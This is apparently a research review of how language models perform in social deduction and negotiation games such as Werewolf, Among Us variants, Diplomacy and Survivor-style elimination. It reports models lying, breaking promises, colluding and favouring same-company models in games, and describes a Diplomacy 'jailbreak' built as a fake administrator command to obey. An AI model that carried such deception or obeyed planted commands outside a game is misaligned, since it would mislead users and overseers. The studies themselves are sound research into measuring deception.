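The Impostor Game is a social deduction game in which three of the four players have the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, has a related one. Each player gives one clue about their word, and then the players vote once on who the impostor is. *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu) reports results from 90,720 games with nine models. Impostors won between 27.8 and 69.0 percent of the time, depending on the model.

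If the players voted someone out at random, the impostor would escape three times in four. Even the most successful impostors escaped less often than that, so the descriptions seem to help the group.

Fu randomised the speaking order and found that speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.64), even though a late speaker has heard more clues to imitate. Speaking last helped the mafiosos in Costa and Vicente's game, so the effect of speaking order evidently depends on the game. The last word may matter more there because the mafioso is answering an accusation.

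An impostor can gain from listening to the other players. *SocialGym* includes a similar six-player game, Undercover, in which nobody knows whether their own word is the odd one out. In one game, two GPT-5-mini players had "microscope" while the others had "telescope". After someone mentioned an observatory, one of the two spoke of bringing the object there to study distant objects in the sky, and the pair went on to win. Undercover players who switched to describing the other group's word were voted out in the first round 19 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who kept describing their own. Only GPT-5-mini, of the ten models, made this switch.

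To measure influence, Fu treated the votes as a network linking the players. A player's centrality in this network correlated strongly (about 0.87) with "coalition efficiency", a measure of the player's actual influence. Both measures appear to depend on how the players voted, which may explain some of the correlation. Models that were better at detecting impostors also tended to get better results, but that correlation (0.61) could be due to chance. Players who knew who their teammates were did worse than players who did not, so this knowledge does not guarantee better coordination, and a model may even give itself away by acting on it.

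### Game Arena's Werewolf board

Game Arena has the largest set of rated mixed-table games covered here, with 31,472 games of eight-player Werewolf. It assigns roles at random. If the models shared the seats evenly, each played more than 22,000 games, including nearly 3,000 as the Seer. That is enough to measure a model's win rate as the Seer to within about two percentage points, and to average out the luck of good and bad partners.

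Random seating still distorts results slightly if each model holds at most one seat per table, because the best model always has weaker teammates and the worst always has stronger ones. This brings the models' results closer together than they would be in team matches, but should rarely change their order.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places when Google announced the leaderboard in February 2026. Kelly attributes their success to noticing when players' votes contradicted their public claims and using this to win over teammates. The technical report of September 2026 also ranks these two models highest, both with positive contributions on the minority and majority sides. GPT-5 mini ranks last, with strongly negative contributions in every role. Some of the models in between are weak in a particular role, such as the Seer.

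These are the latest published standings, but they still cover only the models entered as of February 2026, including GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They include none of the newer models in Patel's benchmark, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show which model is best at Werewolf now.

Google runs the platform, and its researchers chose the rules after self-play trials with Gemini 3 Pro, so the set-up may unintentionally favor Gemini models. Gemini models do not lead every game on the platform, though; in poker, GPT-5.2 ranked first and Gemini 3 Pro eighth out of ten. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the harness and the full game records, so outsiders can test the Werewolf result with other prompts and rules.

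### Where the rankings agree and clash

GPT-5-mini came first among *SocialGym*'s ten models, fifth of seven in Foaster's Werewolf matches, and last on Game Arena's board. These results are compatible because its opponents were mostly small models in *SocialGym* and frontier models on Game Arena. A reader who saw only one ranking could easily misjudge how good the model is.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to reconcile, because it came last in Foaster's benchmark but performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Avalon against GPT-5.4. Weaker opponents cannot explain the Avalon result, since GPT-5.4 is newer than any model in Foaster's original field. Avalon may suit the model better because team votes and quest results give it more to reason from than speeches do. Averaging over roles could also hide a weakness when playing one side.

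The studies agree more closely that models differ mainly on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players. In Undercover, the models' ratings ranged from 815 to 1,521 on the majority side, but only from 781 to 995 on the minority side. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B differed widely only when they had to find the spies. One team in the NeurIPS competition raised its villagers' win rate from 16 to 60 percent with a better agent, while its Mafia won between 88 and 96 percent of games throughout. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in Patel's benchmark also comes mainly from the good side, and Mirakhor's results for Among Us fit the same pattern.

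A high overall rank in these games therefore reflects good detection more often than good deception. The minority side starts with more information and often beats weak opponents without much skill, so a good liar stands out less. GPT-5 is the clearest exception. In Foaster's benchmark, it led the next-best model by 340 points as the wolves and by 116 as the villagers, so a very strong deceiver can still stand out when the villagers are good enough to catch the others.

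## Diplomacy and other games of every player for itself

Diplomacy players don't share credit for a win with teammates, but each player's result depends on six rivals, any of whom may change allies during the game. The same is true of a newer kind of game in which models vote each other out until one is left.

### Cicero and its promises

Meta's Cicero brought language models into Diplomacy in 2022. Its planning engine predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to suit the plan. Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It got more than twice the human players' average score and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

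That result doesn't show whether Cicero won through strategy or communication. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined this in games between people and Cicero, in which the people marked the messages they thought deceptive. According to Duffy and colleagues' summary, Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. So even a win against people in a game built around negotiation is weak evidence of negotiating skill.

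Cicero's honesty is also disputed. Its designers meant it to be "largely honest and helpful" and never to "intentionally backstab" an ally. A news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026), reports that it nevertheless made promises it never intended to keep and broke alliances when that helped it. If a promise contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent, it was a lie. If it matched the plan and Cicero broke it after calculating a better move, Cicero was unreliable but had not lied. Cross makes the more serious charge of lying, though only at second hand. Anyone who wants to measure deception has to distinguish the two cases, which requires more evidence than the broken promises themselves.

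### Fifteen runs of AI Diplomacy

Every's AI Diplomacy, from June 2025, used ordinary chat models without Cicero's planning engine. Seven of the 18 models played at a time, and each could send up to five messages before the powers wrote their orders. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy* reports 15 runs of 1 to 36 hours each, while Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) mentions "dozens of games". OpenAI's o3 did far better than the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won one game.

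o3 won largely by deceit. Playing Italy in one game, it told different players different false stories for more than 40 game years, and assured Germany (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its friendship while arranging Germany's downfall. In another sequence it led a coalition to stop Germany from winning, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then took the victory itself. Other models lost for less interesting reasons. QwQ-32B, as England, wrote 300-word messages and was out early.

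Claude Opus 4, by contrast, refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. According to Firstpost, it believed a promise of a four-way draw and was then betrayed. The contest's published rules mention no draws, only a race to 18 supply centers, so Claude may have been too trusting as well as too peaceful.

If Every shared the seats in its 15 runs equally among the 18 models, each model played about six games. Even if all the models were equally good, each winning one game in seven on average, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one of them won three or more of its six games. A model singled out for having the most wins therefore needs a very good record for that record to be good evidence of skill. If o3 played in all 15 games, six or more wins would be hard to attribute to luck (about 1 chance in 75), and five would be borderline. The order of the models below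 o3 is almost worthless as a ranking.

The runs are better evidence about behavior, because a single game contains hundreds of messages and diary entries. One well-documented scheme is enough to show that o3 could plan a long deception. It is harder to show that a model rarely or never deceives. Even if Claude Opus 4 betrayed nobody in six games, it could still betray someone in as many as 39 percent of games.

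### France against six copies of a small model

Duffy and colleagues built their benchmark on the same project but fixed nearly everything that varied in Every's version. The model being tested always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each test consisted of 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and each game ended by the game year 1925 at the latest.

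An army cannot cross water by itself, so the harness works out routes separately for armies and fleets. This means the model doesn't have to do most of the map-reading, but it still has to remember what it agreed to. When it writes its orders, it sees only its own summary of the negotiations, which is supposed to record its agreements and whether it intends to keep them.

The score for each game is

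score = last year alive + supply centers + (1925 − year of victory, if the model won)

The published scores imply that the years count from 1900. France scores 25 + 3 = 28 if it keeps its three home centers and does nothing else until 1925, and 10 if it loses its last center in 1910. Ending with 17 centers scores 42, and winning with 18 in the final year scores only 43, but winning in 1912 scores 25 + 18 + 13 = 56. An average of 41 might therefore come from a player that ends with 16 centers every time and never wins, or from one that wins a quarter of its games quickly and gets moderate scores in the rest.

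These are the averages, with 95 percent margins, next to each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers:

| Model | Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1,396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
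| Qwen3-235B | 1,397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1,345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1,319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the overall pattern is now of more interest than the individual scores. Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better, and the bottom of the table supports this: Gemma 3 12B did little better than a France that never moves. Higher in the table, size predicts scores less well. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve, yet it beat Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Arena ratings and Diplomacy scores have a correlation of 0.65, so the ratings account for about 42 percent of the variation in the scores. The top six models are within 3.1 points of each other, which is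 too close for 20 games to separate them.

o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score but not the same standing with their neighbours. The other powers, which rated every relationship from enemy to ally, stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large military. Duffy and colleagues suspected that such friendships held o3 back, since it might hesitate to take land from its allies. They had both models play again without negotiation, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points, which is no lead at all, to 3.1 (*p* = 0.021). The result fits their explanation. It also fits a duller one, in which o3 was the better tactician all along and Kimi-K2 gained more than o3 from being allowed to talk.

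### Lies, apologies and a fake command

To test an idea without playing whole games, Duffy and colleagues also saved single positions and replayed them 30 to 120 times. This takes about one eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need.

The persuasion experiment began from a position in 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to improve relations and was prompted to use one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak". The jailbreak was a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey and answer "Yes, my liege." Mistral-Small played all the targets. Each model playing Turkey had 20 trials per method, and any change from "enemy" to a better relationship counted as a success.

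Lies and apologies worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, and GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success without the jailbreak. The size of the jailbreak's advantage is unclear. The paper reports success rates of 31 percent for jailbreaks and 11 percent for lies, but elsewhere it reports that the jailbreak succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and shifted allegiance more than twice as much.

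The results do not show that deceit beats argument among language models in general, because the only target was one small model. The first version of the paper treated the results as a sign of how vulnerable models are, but the version published in March 2026 limits the claim to Mistral-Small "and possibly other models". The "sincere" apology was also written on instruction, so it is unclear whether it should count as honest. The experiment recorded what the targets wrote about Turkey, not whether they stopped attacking it.

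### "Conquistadors, not castle guards"

With the original prompt, the smaller models mostly ordered their units to hold. Mistral-Small did so 58.9 percent of the time. Duffy and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in three steps. They first added a mild instruction to support the model's own attacks before those of its allies, and holds fell to 45.8 percent. Next they used a stronger version that described nearly every hold as a wasted turn, and holds fell to 40.8 percent. Finally, they told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and that holding meant a win rate of zero, and holds fell to 24.1 percent.

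The last prompt also raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Twenty games is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. Unless frontier models gain as much from the same prompt, the result also means that the benchmark leaves little room for higher scores, because a well-prompted 24-billion-parameter model already wins nearly every game as France.

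The standard prompts also influence how models play. Duffy and colleagues kept them simple to see how models behave "out-of-the-box", but the basic instructions for every power advise expanding aggressively, so a model that holds back in these games is going against its instructions.

Smaller changes to the prompt also helped. In replays with Devstral-Small in every seat, more of its orders succeeded when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list, when it explained support orders with twelve examples, and when it left out the orders from earlier turns. Models tended to be influenced by their old orders. In hidden-role games, however, a fuller record helps players catch liars, so the best amount of memory evidently depends on the task.

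### Counting broken promises

To measure betrayal, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pick out the promises in France's messages. A second copy then checked France's next orders against those promises. They did this for eight games with each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between.

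The rates depend heavily on what was promised:

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack, or to protect | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| To stay out of a conflict | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| To attack together | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| To support another power | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategy, with models keeping promises that require little of them and breaking those that would restrict them. A simpler explanation is that many of these "betrayals" may be mistakes in writing orders. Staying out of a conflict takes no effort, but supporting an ally requires a correctly written order, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The prompt's list of possible orders also leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model has to work those orders out from the map.

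The promises in the top two rows are better evidence, since a model can keep them by doing nothing. Kimi-K2 broke 49 percent of its defensive promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 19 percent. The top two rows account for most of the overall gap between the models. Kimi-K2 made more promises of joint attacks than the others, but if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them.

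The judging is not very reliable. Three judges agreed on 84 percent of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All three were GPT-4o at different settings, so a systematic error in that model would not show up as disagreement. A broken promise also doesn't show whether the model intended to keep it. A stricter count would include only cases where a model's private reasoning contradicts what it tells other players, as *So Long Sucker* does for another game of alliances.

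### Unequal countries and king-making

At the start, twelve of the supply centers are unclaimed. Even a power that captured all twelve would have to take three more from its rivals to win, or two in Russia's case. The difficulty depends on the country's position. Turkey and England are at the edges of the map and can defend a narrow front. Austria has neighbors on nearly every side, and an Italian army in Venice can attack the Austrian center of Trieste on the first turn. Experienced players usually count France among the strongest countries and Austria and Italy among the weakest.

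If France won 20 percent of games among equal players and Austria won 8 percent, an average model playing 20 games with each country would win four as France and one or two as Austria. An evaluator who ignored the country would conclude that two different models had played. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France before the prompts changed, about twice the one in seven expected if all countries were equal. If its opponents were also copies of Devstral-Small, as in the benchmark, the higher win rate may come from the advantage of playing France, but ten games are too few to tell.

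Neighbours matter at least as much. Duffy and colleagues describe two games in which Kimi-K2 played very differently. As France, next to Devstral-Small's Italy, it threatened to invade unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy complied fully, and Kimi-K2 invaded anyway a year and a half later. As Turkey, next to o3's Russia, it still had a defensible position when o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, but it gave way, and o3 took the city and pressed on toward Ankara. Kimi-K2 would therefore have looked ruthless or timid in a tournament depending on whether it was seated beside weak models or o3.

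By 1905 Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, was beaten. o3 asked it to disband its last fleet and promised in exchange an honorable exit and no harassment in future games, although nothing suggests that the models would remember this one. Kimi-K2 agreed and also shared intelligence about Italy's plans. That probably changed little, but a losing player can sometimes decide who wins, which players call king-making. Suppose Germany has 17 centers, one short of a win, while Turkey has two and no hope of winning. In autumn Germany attacks Warsaw with two units. The Russian army there has the support of a Turkish army in Ukraine, so the two sides are equal and the attack fails. Without that support Germany would take Warsaw and win, so Turkey decides whether Germany gets a victory or a stalemate.

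The prompts give a player who cannot reach 18 centers no reason to prefer one winner to another. The order prompt sets 18 as the goal and adds, "Nothing else will do". Such a player may reward an old ally, punish a traitor, or respond to whoever wrote last. Winning its support is partly skill, since o3 kept its neighbours friendly while it grew, and partly luck, but the result sheet does not separate the two.

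### What balance costs

Rotating seven models so that each plays all seven countries takes seven games. Every's 18 models would have needed 18 games, but the contest had only 15 runs, so it could not have given every model every country.

Rotating models through the countries does not by itself balance their neighbours, because the same model may always play Germany when another plays France. Putting every pair of models into every pair of countries once takes 42 games for seven models and at least 306 for 18. Duffy and colleagues paid about $250 for o3's 20 games, nearly all of it for o3's own seat. With seven models as expensive as o3, 42 games would have cost roughly $3,500. Even then, the margin of error on an average model's win rate of 14 percent would be about ±11 percentage points. Balancing the neighbours removes the bias but leaves most of the noise, and it does not reduce king-making.

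Keeping the country and the opponents fixed is much cheaper, because each new model needs only 20 games, however many models have already been tested. Judging by how much o3's results varied, distinguishing two models whose true scores are two points apart would still take about 200 games per model, which would cost about $2,500 for o3 alone.

With this design, the result applies only to playing France against Devstral-Small opponents. A model gets a great deal of credit for exploiting gullible opponents but none for being good at holding off two hostile neighbours as Austria. A sensible compromise would keep the fixed opponents and play three games as each of the seven countries, for a total of 21 games, one more than now. Three games are too few to show much about play as any single country, but the average would no longer depend on a model's particular skill at playing France.

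### Voting each other out

In *Agent Island*, seven different models, under random names, play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Unlike Diplomacy, it has no map or unequal countries. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private talk, makes a public pitch for staying in, then votes in secret to eliminate somebody. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so a player who gets ahead by betraying others has to ask them for their votes.

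In results published in May 2026, covering 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill score of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. The Plackett–Luce formula behind these scores gives GPT-5.5 a 48 percent chance of winning a game against six models that each score 1, compared with 14 percent if all seven were equal. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is well outside the margin of error, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are too close to rank reliably. The results do not include GPT-6 Astra or the other models released since.

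In the third round of one published game, a player called QSZX pointed out that two others, PXBB and XTFR, were using nearly identical phrases about what to punish, and accused them of coordinating. The accusation was correct, and PXBB had said in its own pitch that the two had agreed on a rule. But PXBB, XTFR and a third player who had pacts with both voted QSZX out, on the ground that their rule forbade accusing people of coordination. PXBB and XTFR went on to the final, and PXBB won. In Werewolf, a villager who exposes a conspiracy helps a majority that wants to know about it, but three of the five players in this game were part of the conspiracy.

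The Elimination Game is an earlier contest of the same type. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, has eight models speak once in public each round, in at most 80 words. The models then rank each other as partners for three short private exchanges before voting in secret. When two players remain, the eliminated players vote to choose the winner. GPT-4.5 Preview led the early-2025 table with a TrueSkill rating of 6.68, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode at 6.66 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.32, though this ranking is now out of date. Oddly, o1, then one of the best reasoning models, came only ninth of 24, behind several models that answered without reasoning first. One possible reason is that charm matters more than calculation in messages of 30 to 80 words.

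### Votes for one's own maker

In *Agent Island*, Murphy measured how much jurors favor finalists from their own company, using finals between models from different companies and adjusting for some companies' finalists being more popular with all jurors. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95 percent interval 4.7 to 11.8). The figure was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. Given the number of votes, the estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) could each be due to chance.

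The players' names are random, so a juror could recognise a model from its own company only by its style. It may also favour that model without recognising it, because models from one company presumably have similar training and may prefer the same sort of argument. Either way, in an evenly matched final, replacing one neutral juror with an OpenAI juror would raise an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. A pool with many OpenAI models therefore somewhat inflates the results of all of them. This cannot explain why GPT-5.5 is so far ahead of GPT-5.2, because both would gain from it equally.

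### Is Claude peaceful?

The most quoted finding from AI Diplomacy is that Claude will lose rather than betray another player. Duffy and colleagues' second piece of evidence for this is that as the models in their games gained supply centers, all but Claude Opus 4 came to rate the other powers as enemies.

In a news aggregator's account of Diplomacy games from September 2026, the results were almost the reverse, with Claude models lying most and GPT-6 Astra leading without needing to lie. This secondhand claim is weak evidence unless we know the number of games, the wording of the prompts and what counted as a lie. Even if accurate, it doesn't necessarily show that Claude prefers to lie. A winning player has less reason to lie than a losing one, so GPT-6 Astra's honesty may be as much a result of its lead as a trait of the model.

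The models are also different. More than a year of releases separates Claude Opus 4 from the Claude models of September 2026, and knowing which company made a model is a poor way to predict how it will play. In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games, Claude Opus 5.5 deceived a whole village when its role required it.

In other games, however, Claude models were already breaking alliances and deceiving opponents in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also took part in AI Diplomacy, came near the top of the Elimination Game. In one message, it called another player its closest ally throughout and explained that it now had to break the alliance because that player would be too strong in the final. In Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold cards they may not have, Imran found that all the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, deceived selectively in order to win. Diplomacy lets a player stay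 within its borders for years without attacking anyone, whereas the Elimination Game forces everyone to vote against somebody every round, and Coup is hard to play without bluffing.

*When Agents Lie* found the same dependence on the game in a controlled setting. It had three frontier models, including GPT-5.2, announce their moves in six repeated games, and compared the announcements with the models' private plans and actual moves. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. If one model's honesty varies that much between games, a difference between two years' Diplomacy results, obtained with different opponents and probably different prompts, is not enough to show that Claude's character changed.

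## Studies of single statements and of the models' internal activity

A game's result may not show how well a model lied or reasoned. A wolf can lie well and still lose because its partner gave itself away, and a village can win even though most of its players suspected the wrong people. Researchers therefore grade individual statements and votes, or examine the model's internal activity as it plays. Foaster took a small step in this direction by tracking how each speech changed the villagers' voting intentions. Most such studies require knowing which statements were lies, which is harder to establish than who won.

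### What counts as a lie

In one of Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower, Harper, playing the Demon, made a true accusation against Alex, a minion, in order to mislead. A villager who misremembers an earlier vote, by contrast, says something false without meaning to mislead.

Researchers define lying and deception in different ways. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for advantage. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the speaker thinks is false. Both definitions of deception cover Harper's accusation if Harper was trying to make the others think Harper was good.

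In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. They leave out intention because it is hard to establish. They accept any of three kinds of evidence about what a model believes: clear information in its prompt, what it says once the pressure to lie is gone, or something its training must have taught it. In a hidden-role game, the prompt is often enough. For example, an impostor states a knowing falsehood if its prompt records that it crawled through a vent into Electrical but it tells the meeting that it was in Medbay.

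A study may show that a statement was false, that the speaker meant to mislead, or only that the speaker had a role that rewards lying. These findings are easy to confuse because players in deceptive roles tend to say more false things.

### Players who grade their own honesty

*WOLF* has speakers label their own statements in an eight-player game of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or made something up. The other players record whether they think the statement was deceptive and give a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Their judgment counts as correct if it matches the speaker's label.

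According to the paper's summary, wolves were deceptive in 31 percent of their turns across 100 games and 7,320 statements. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 percent of the time, but their overall accuracy was 52 percent.

The breakdown by role covers just 324 statements and does not fit the 31 percent figure. Wolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76 percent), and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71 percent). The difference between the roles is well within the margin of error. Villagers have little reason to lie, so they probably applied the label to much milder things, such as hedging or keeping a suspicion to themselves.

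A precision of 71 to 73 percent is about what random accusations would achieve, because 1,228 of the 1,711 judgments in the detection results (72 percent) concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. Precision recalculated from the published counts is 77 percent, only slightly better than chance.

A fairer measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The players' suspicion scores had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58.

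In *WOLF*, the other players flagged 58 percent of omissions, 40 percent of inventions and 51 percent of statements that the speaker called honest. These figures suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that players miss subtle omissions but catch outright inventions.

A self-report can show at most that the speaker regarded its statement as deceptive. Players will label a statement honest if they wrongly believe it is true, and a model may do the same if it doesn't notice that its emphasis is misleading. Having to grade every statement may also change what players say next.

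Some results compare suspicion with players' actual roles and so don't depend on these labels. Average suspicion of wolves rose from 52 percent in the early rounds to 62 percent at the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed at about 45 percent. This suggests that players gradually worked out who the wolves were, though not necessarily by catching lies. In the final averages for each pair of roles, however, villagers suspected the wolves (46 percent) less than their own Seer (54 percent) and Doctor (52 percent). The Seer and the Doctor also have secrets to keep, and suspicion of the Seer fell from 57 to 49 percent after it revealed what it knew.

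The suspicion scores also have a short memory. After each statement, *WOLF* calculates

new suspicion = 0.7 × rating of the latest statement + 0.3 × old suspicion

so the last two statements determine 91 percent of the score. A player who catches a wolf in a contradiction on the first day will have almost no trace of it in its score a few statements later.

### Checking claims against the game log

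A game program tracks where every player was at every moment, so it can check many claims automatically. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game like Among Us with five crew members, one impostor and ten rooms. The players are models that can read images. They receive a map, a picture of their surroundings and a text summary, and have to remember where they have been.

If a player tells the meeting, "I was in the reactor the whole time, and I saw Bob come in," GPT-5.5 splits the sentence into two claims, one about the speaker's location and one about seeing Bob. Ordinary code then compares each claim with the log. The first claim is a near miss if the speaker was in the reactor only briefly. The second is true if the speaker and Bob could see each other there at the time. Claims whose truth can't be determined from the log don't count.

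In a human check of 200 claims, the system had extracted and judged 199 correctly. It also found 220 of the 223 claims that a person identified in 20 speeches. It may miss more than this suggests, because Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 71.6 claims per game from one set of games, while GPT-5.5 extracted 60.4. However, Claude may have split the same statements into more claims.

Yuan and colleagues ran 270 games in 2026, some in self-play and some as team matches. Each model supplied the crew in 90 games and the impostor in 90:

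| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins as crew | 74.4% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| Crew's claims about places and sightings that were false | 11.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Crew's accusations with no support | 9.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Crew ejected the impostor after it told a checkable lie | 58.4% | 80.4% | 86.8% |
| Wins as impostor | 13.3% | 32.2% | 27.8% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate as crew, even though about one in six of its claims about places and sightings was false. Claude's crews made the fewest false claims but were the least likely to eject an impostor that had lied. The table shows that accurate statements and wins need not go together, although 90 games per crew are too few to distinguish the three win rates.

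The crew's false claims are almost certainly mistakes, since crew members have no reason to invent a sighting. One crew member, for example, reported seeing a player who was already dead. These mistakes are more likely to come from poor memory of earlier events than from misreading the images. GPT-5.5 still made the same kinds of error when it played without the images, so misreading them is not the main cause.

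These mistakes make the results for impostors harder to interpret. Of the impostors' checkable claims, 22.1 percent were false, compared with 15.1 percent of the crew's claims about places and sightings. The two figures cover slightly different sets of claims, but they suggest that many of the impostors' false statements are also honest errors. Checking statements against the log can show which ones were false, but not whether the speaker was lying.

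Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models lie crudely, because only 1.3 percent of impostors' false claims were near misses, such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there briefly. This is a narrow test of skill, because it counts even a plausible lie about having been in the next room as crude. A lie that the log easily disproves may still convince other players in the meeting, because they can't see the log. The test also doesn't count true statements that mislead the crew as deception.

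Checking claims also misses deception by action, such as pretending to work at a console. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into Minecraft's three-dimensional world so that researchers can study what players do as well as what they say.

### Winning players as the standard

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices of successful human players as the standard for whether a vote or an argument was wise, which can't be determined from the game log. Its dataset, WereBench, contains more than 80 games from a televised Werewolf show, with 48 players and 15 versions of the rules.

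At decisive moments in a game, a model gets the public information that the best player on the winning side had. It then chooses among nine descriptions of what to do or say, one of which matches what that player did. In a second test, the model says whom it would vote out and which players it thinks are on the other side. Song and colleagues compare the first answer with the best player's actual vote and the second with the true roles.

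In one example, a wolf pretending to be the Guard, a good role, argues that if he were a wolf, a partner would already have given himself up and ended the day, and the wolves would have won. He appears to be defending himself, but he is also telling his partner to give himself up and end the day. The correct answer is the option that describes this hidden signal. Checking whether each statement is true would not reveal it.

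These are the scores of six of the 15 models:

| Model | Choice of speech or strategy | Same vote as the human | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

The models date from 2025, so the ranking is no longer current. Guessing among nine options would score 11 percent, although Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's 31.7 percent as close to random. Most models did best at choosing persuasive statements and did worse at reasoning about deception and about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

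Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead in the first column may be partly an artefact, because Song and colleagues used it to write the questions and answer options, and it might reject its own wrong options more easily. In the other two columns, where it wrote no options, it came second and fifth among the 15 models.

WereBench measures a model's agreement with the best player on the winning side. That player probably made good decisions, but another vote might have been just as good, and some of the player's choices may have worked only because opponents made mistakes. Agreement is more informative about an individual decision than the result of the game is, but measuring it penalises a model that finds a better move.

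Song and colleagues also tested whether models are swayed by how people speak. They rewrote all the speeches as neutral summaries and kept the evidence the same. The decision scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 rose by almost 7 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 1.3 percent. These gains are small but consistent with the idea that some models follow a forceful speaker against the evidence.

### How wolves talk

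If wolves had recognisable habits of speech, researchers might be able to identify wolves without checking any facts. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such habits in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. The games had 12 players each and produced 5,404 usable public speeches.

Comparing the two sides directly would be misleading because roles differ in what they have to talk about. A Seer, for example, has investigations to report, unlike an ordinary villager. Cui and colleagues therefore compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers and adjusted for the length of each speech and the model that gave it.

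Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. Each difference was about 0.07 dictionary matches per 100 words, or roughly one extra match in 1,400 words. Wolves also seemed more emotional, but this result depended almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too"). Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. A wolf that calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is questioning evidence, which need not involve emotion.

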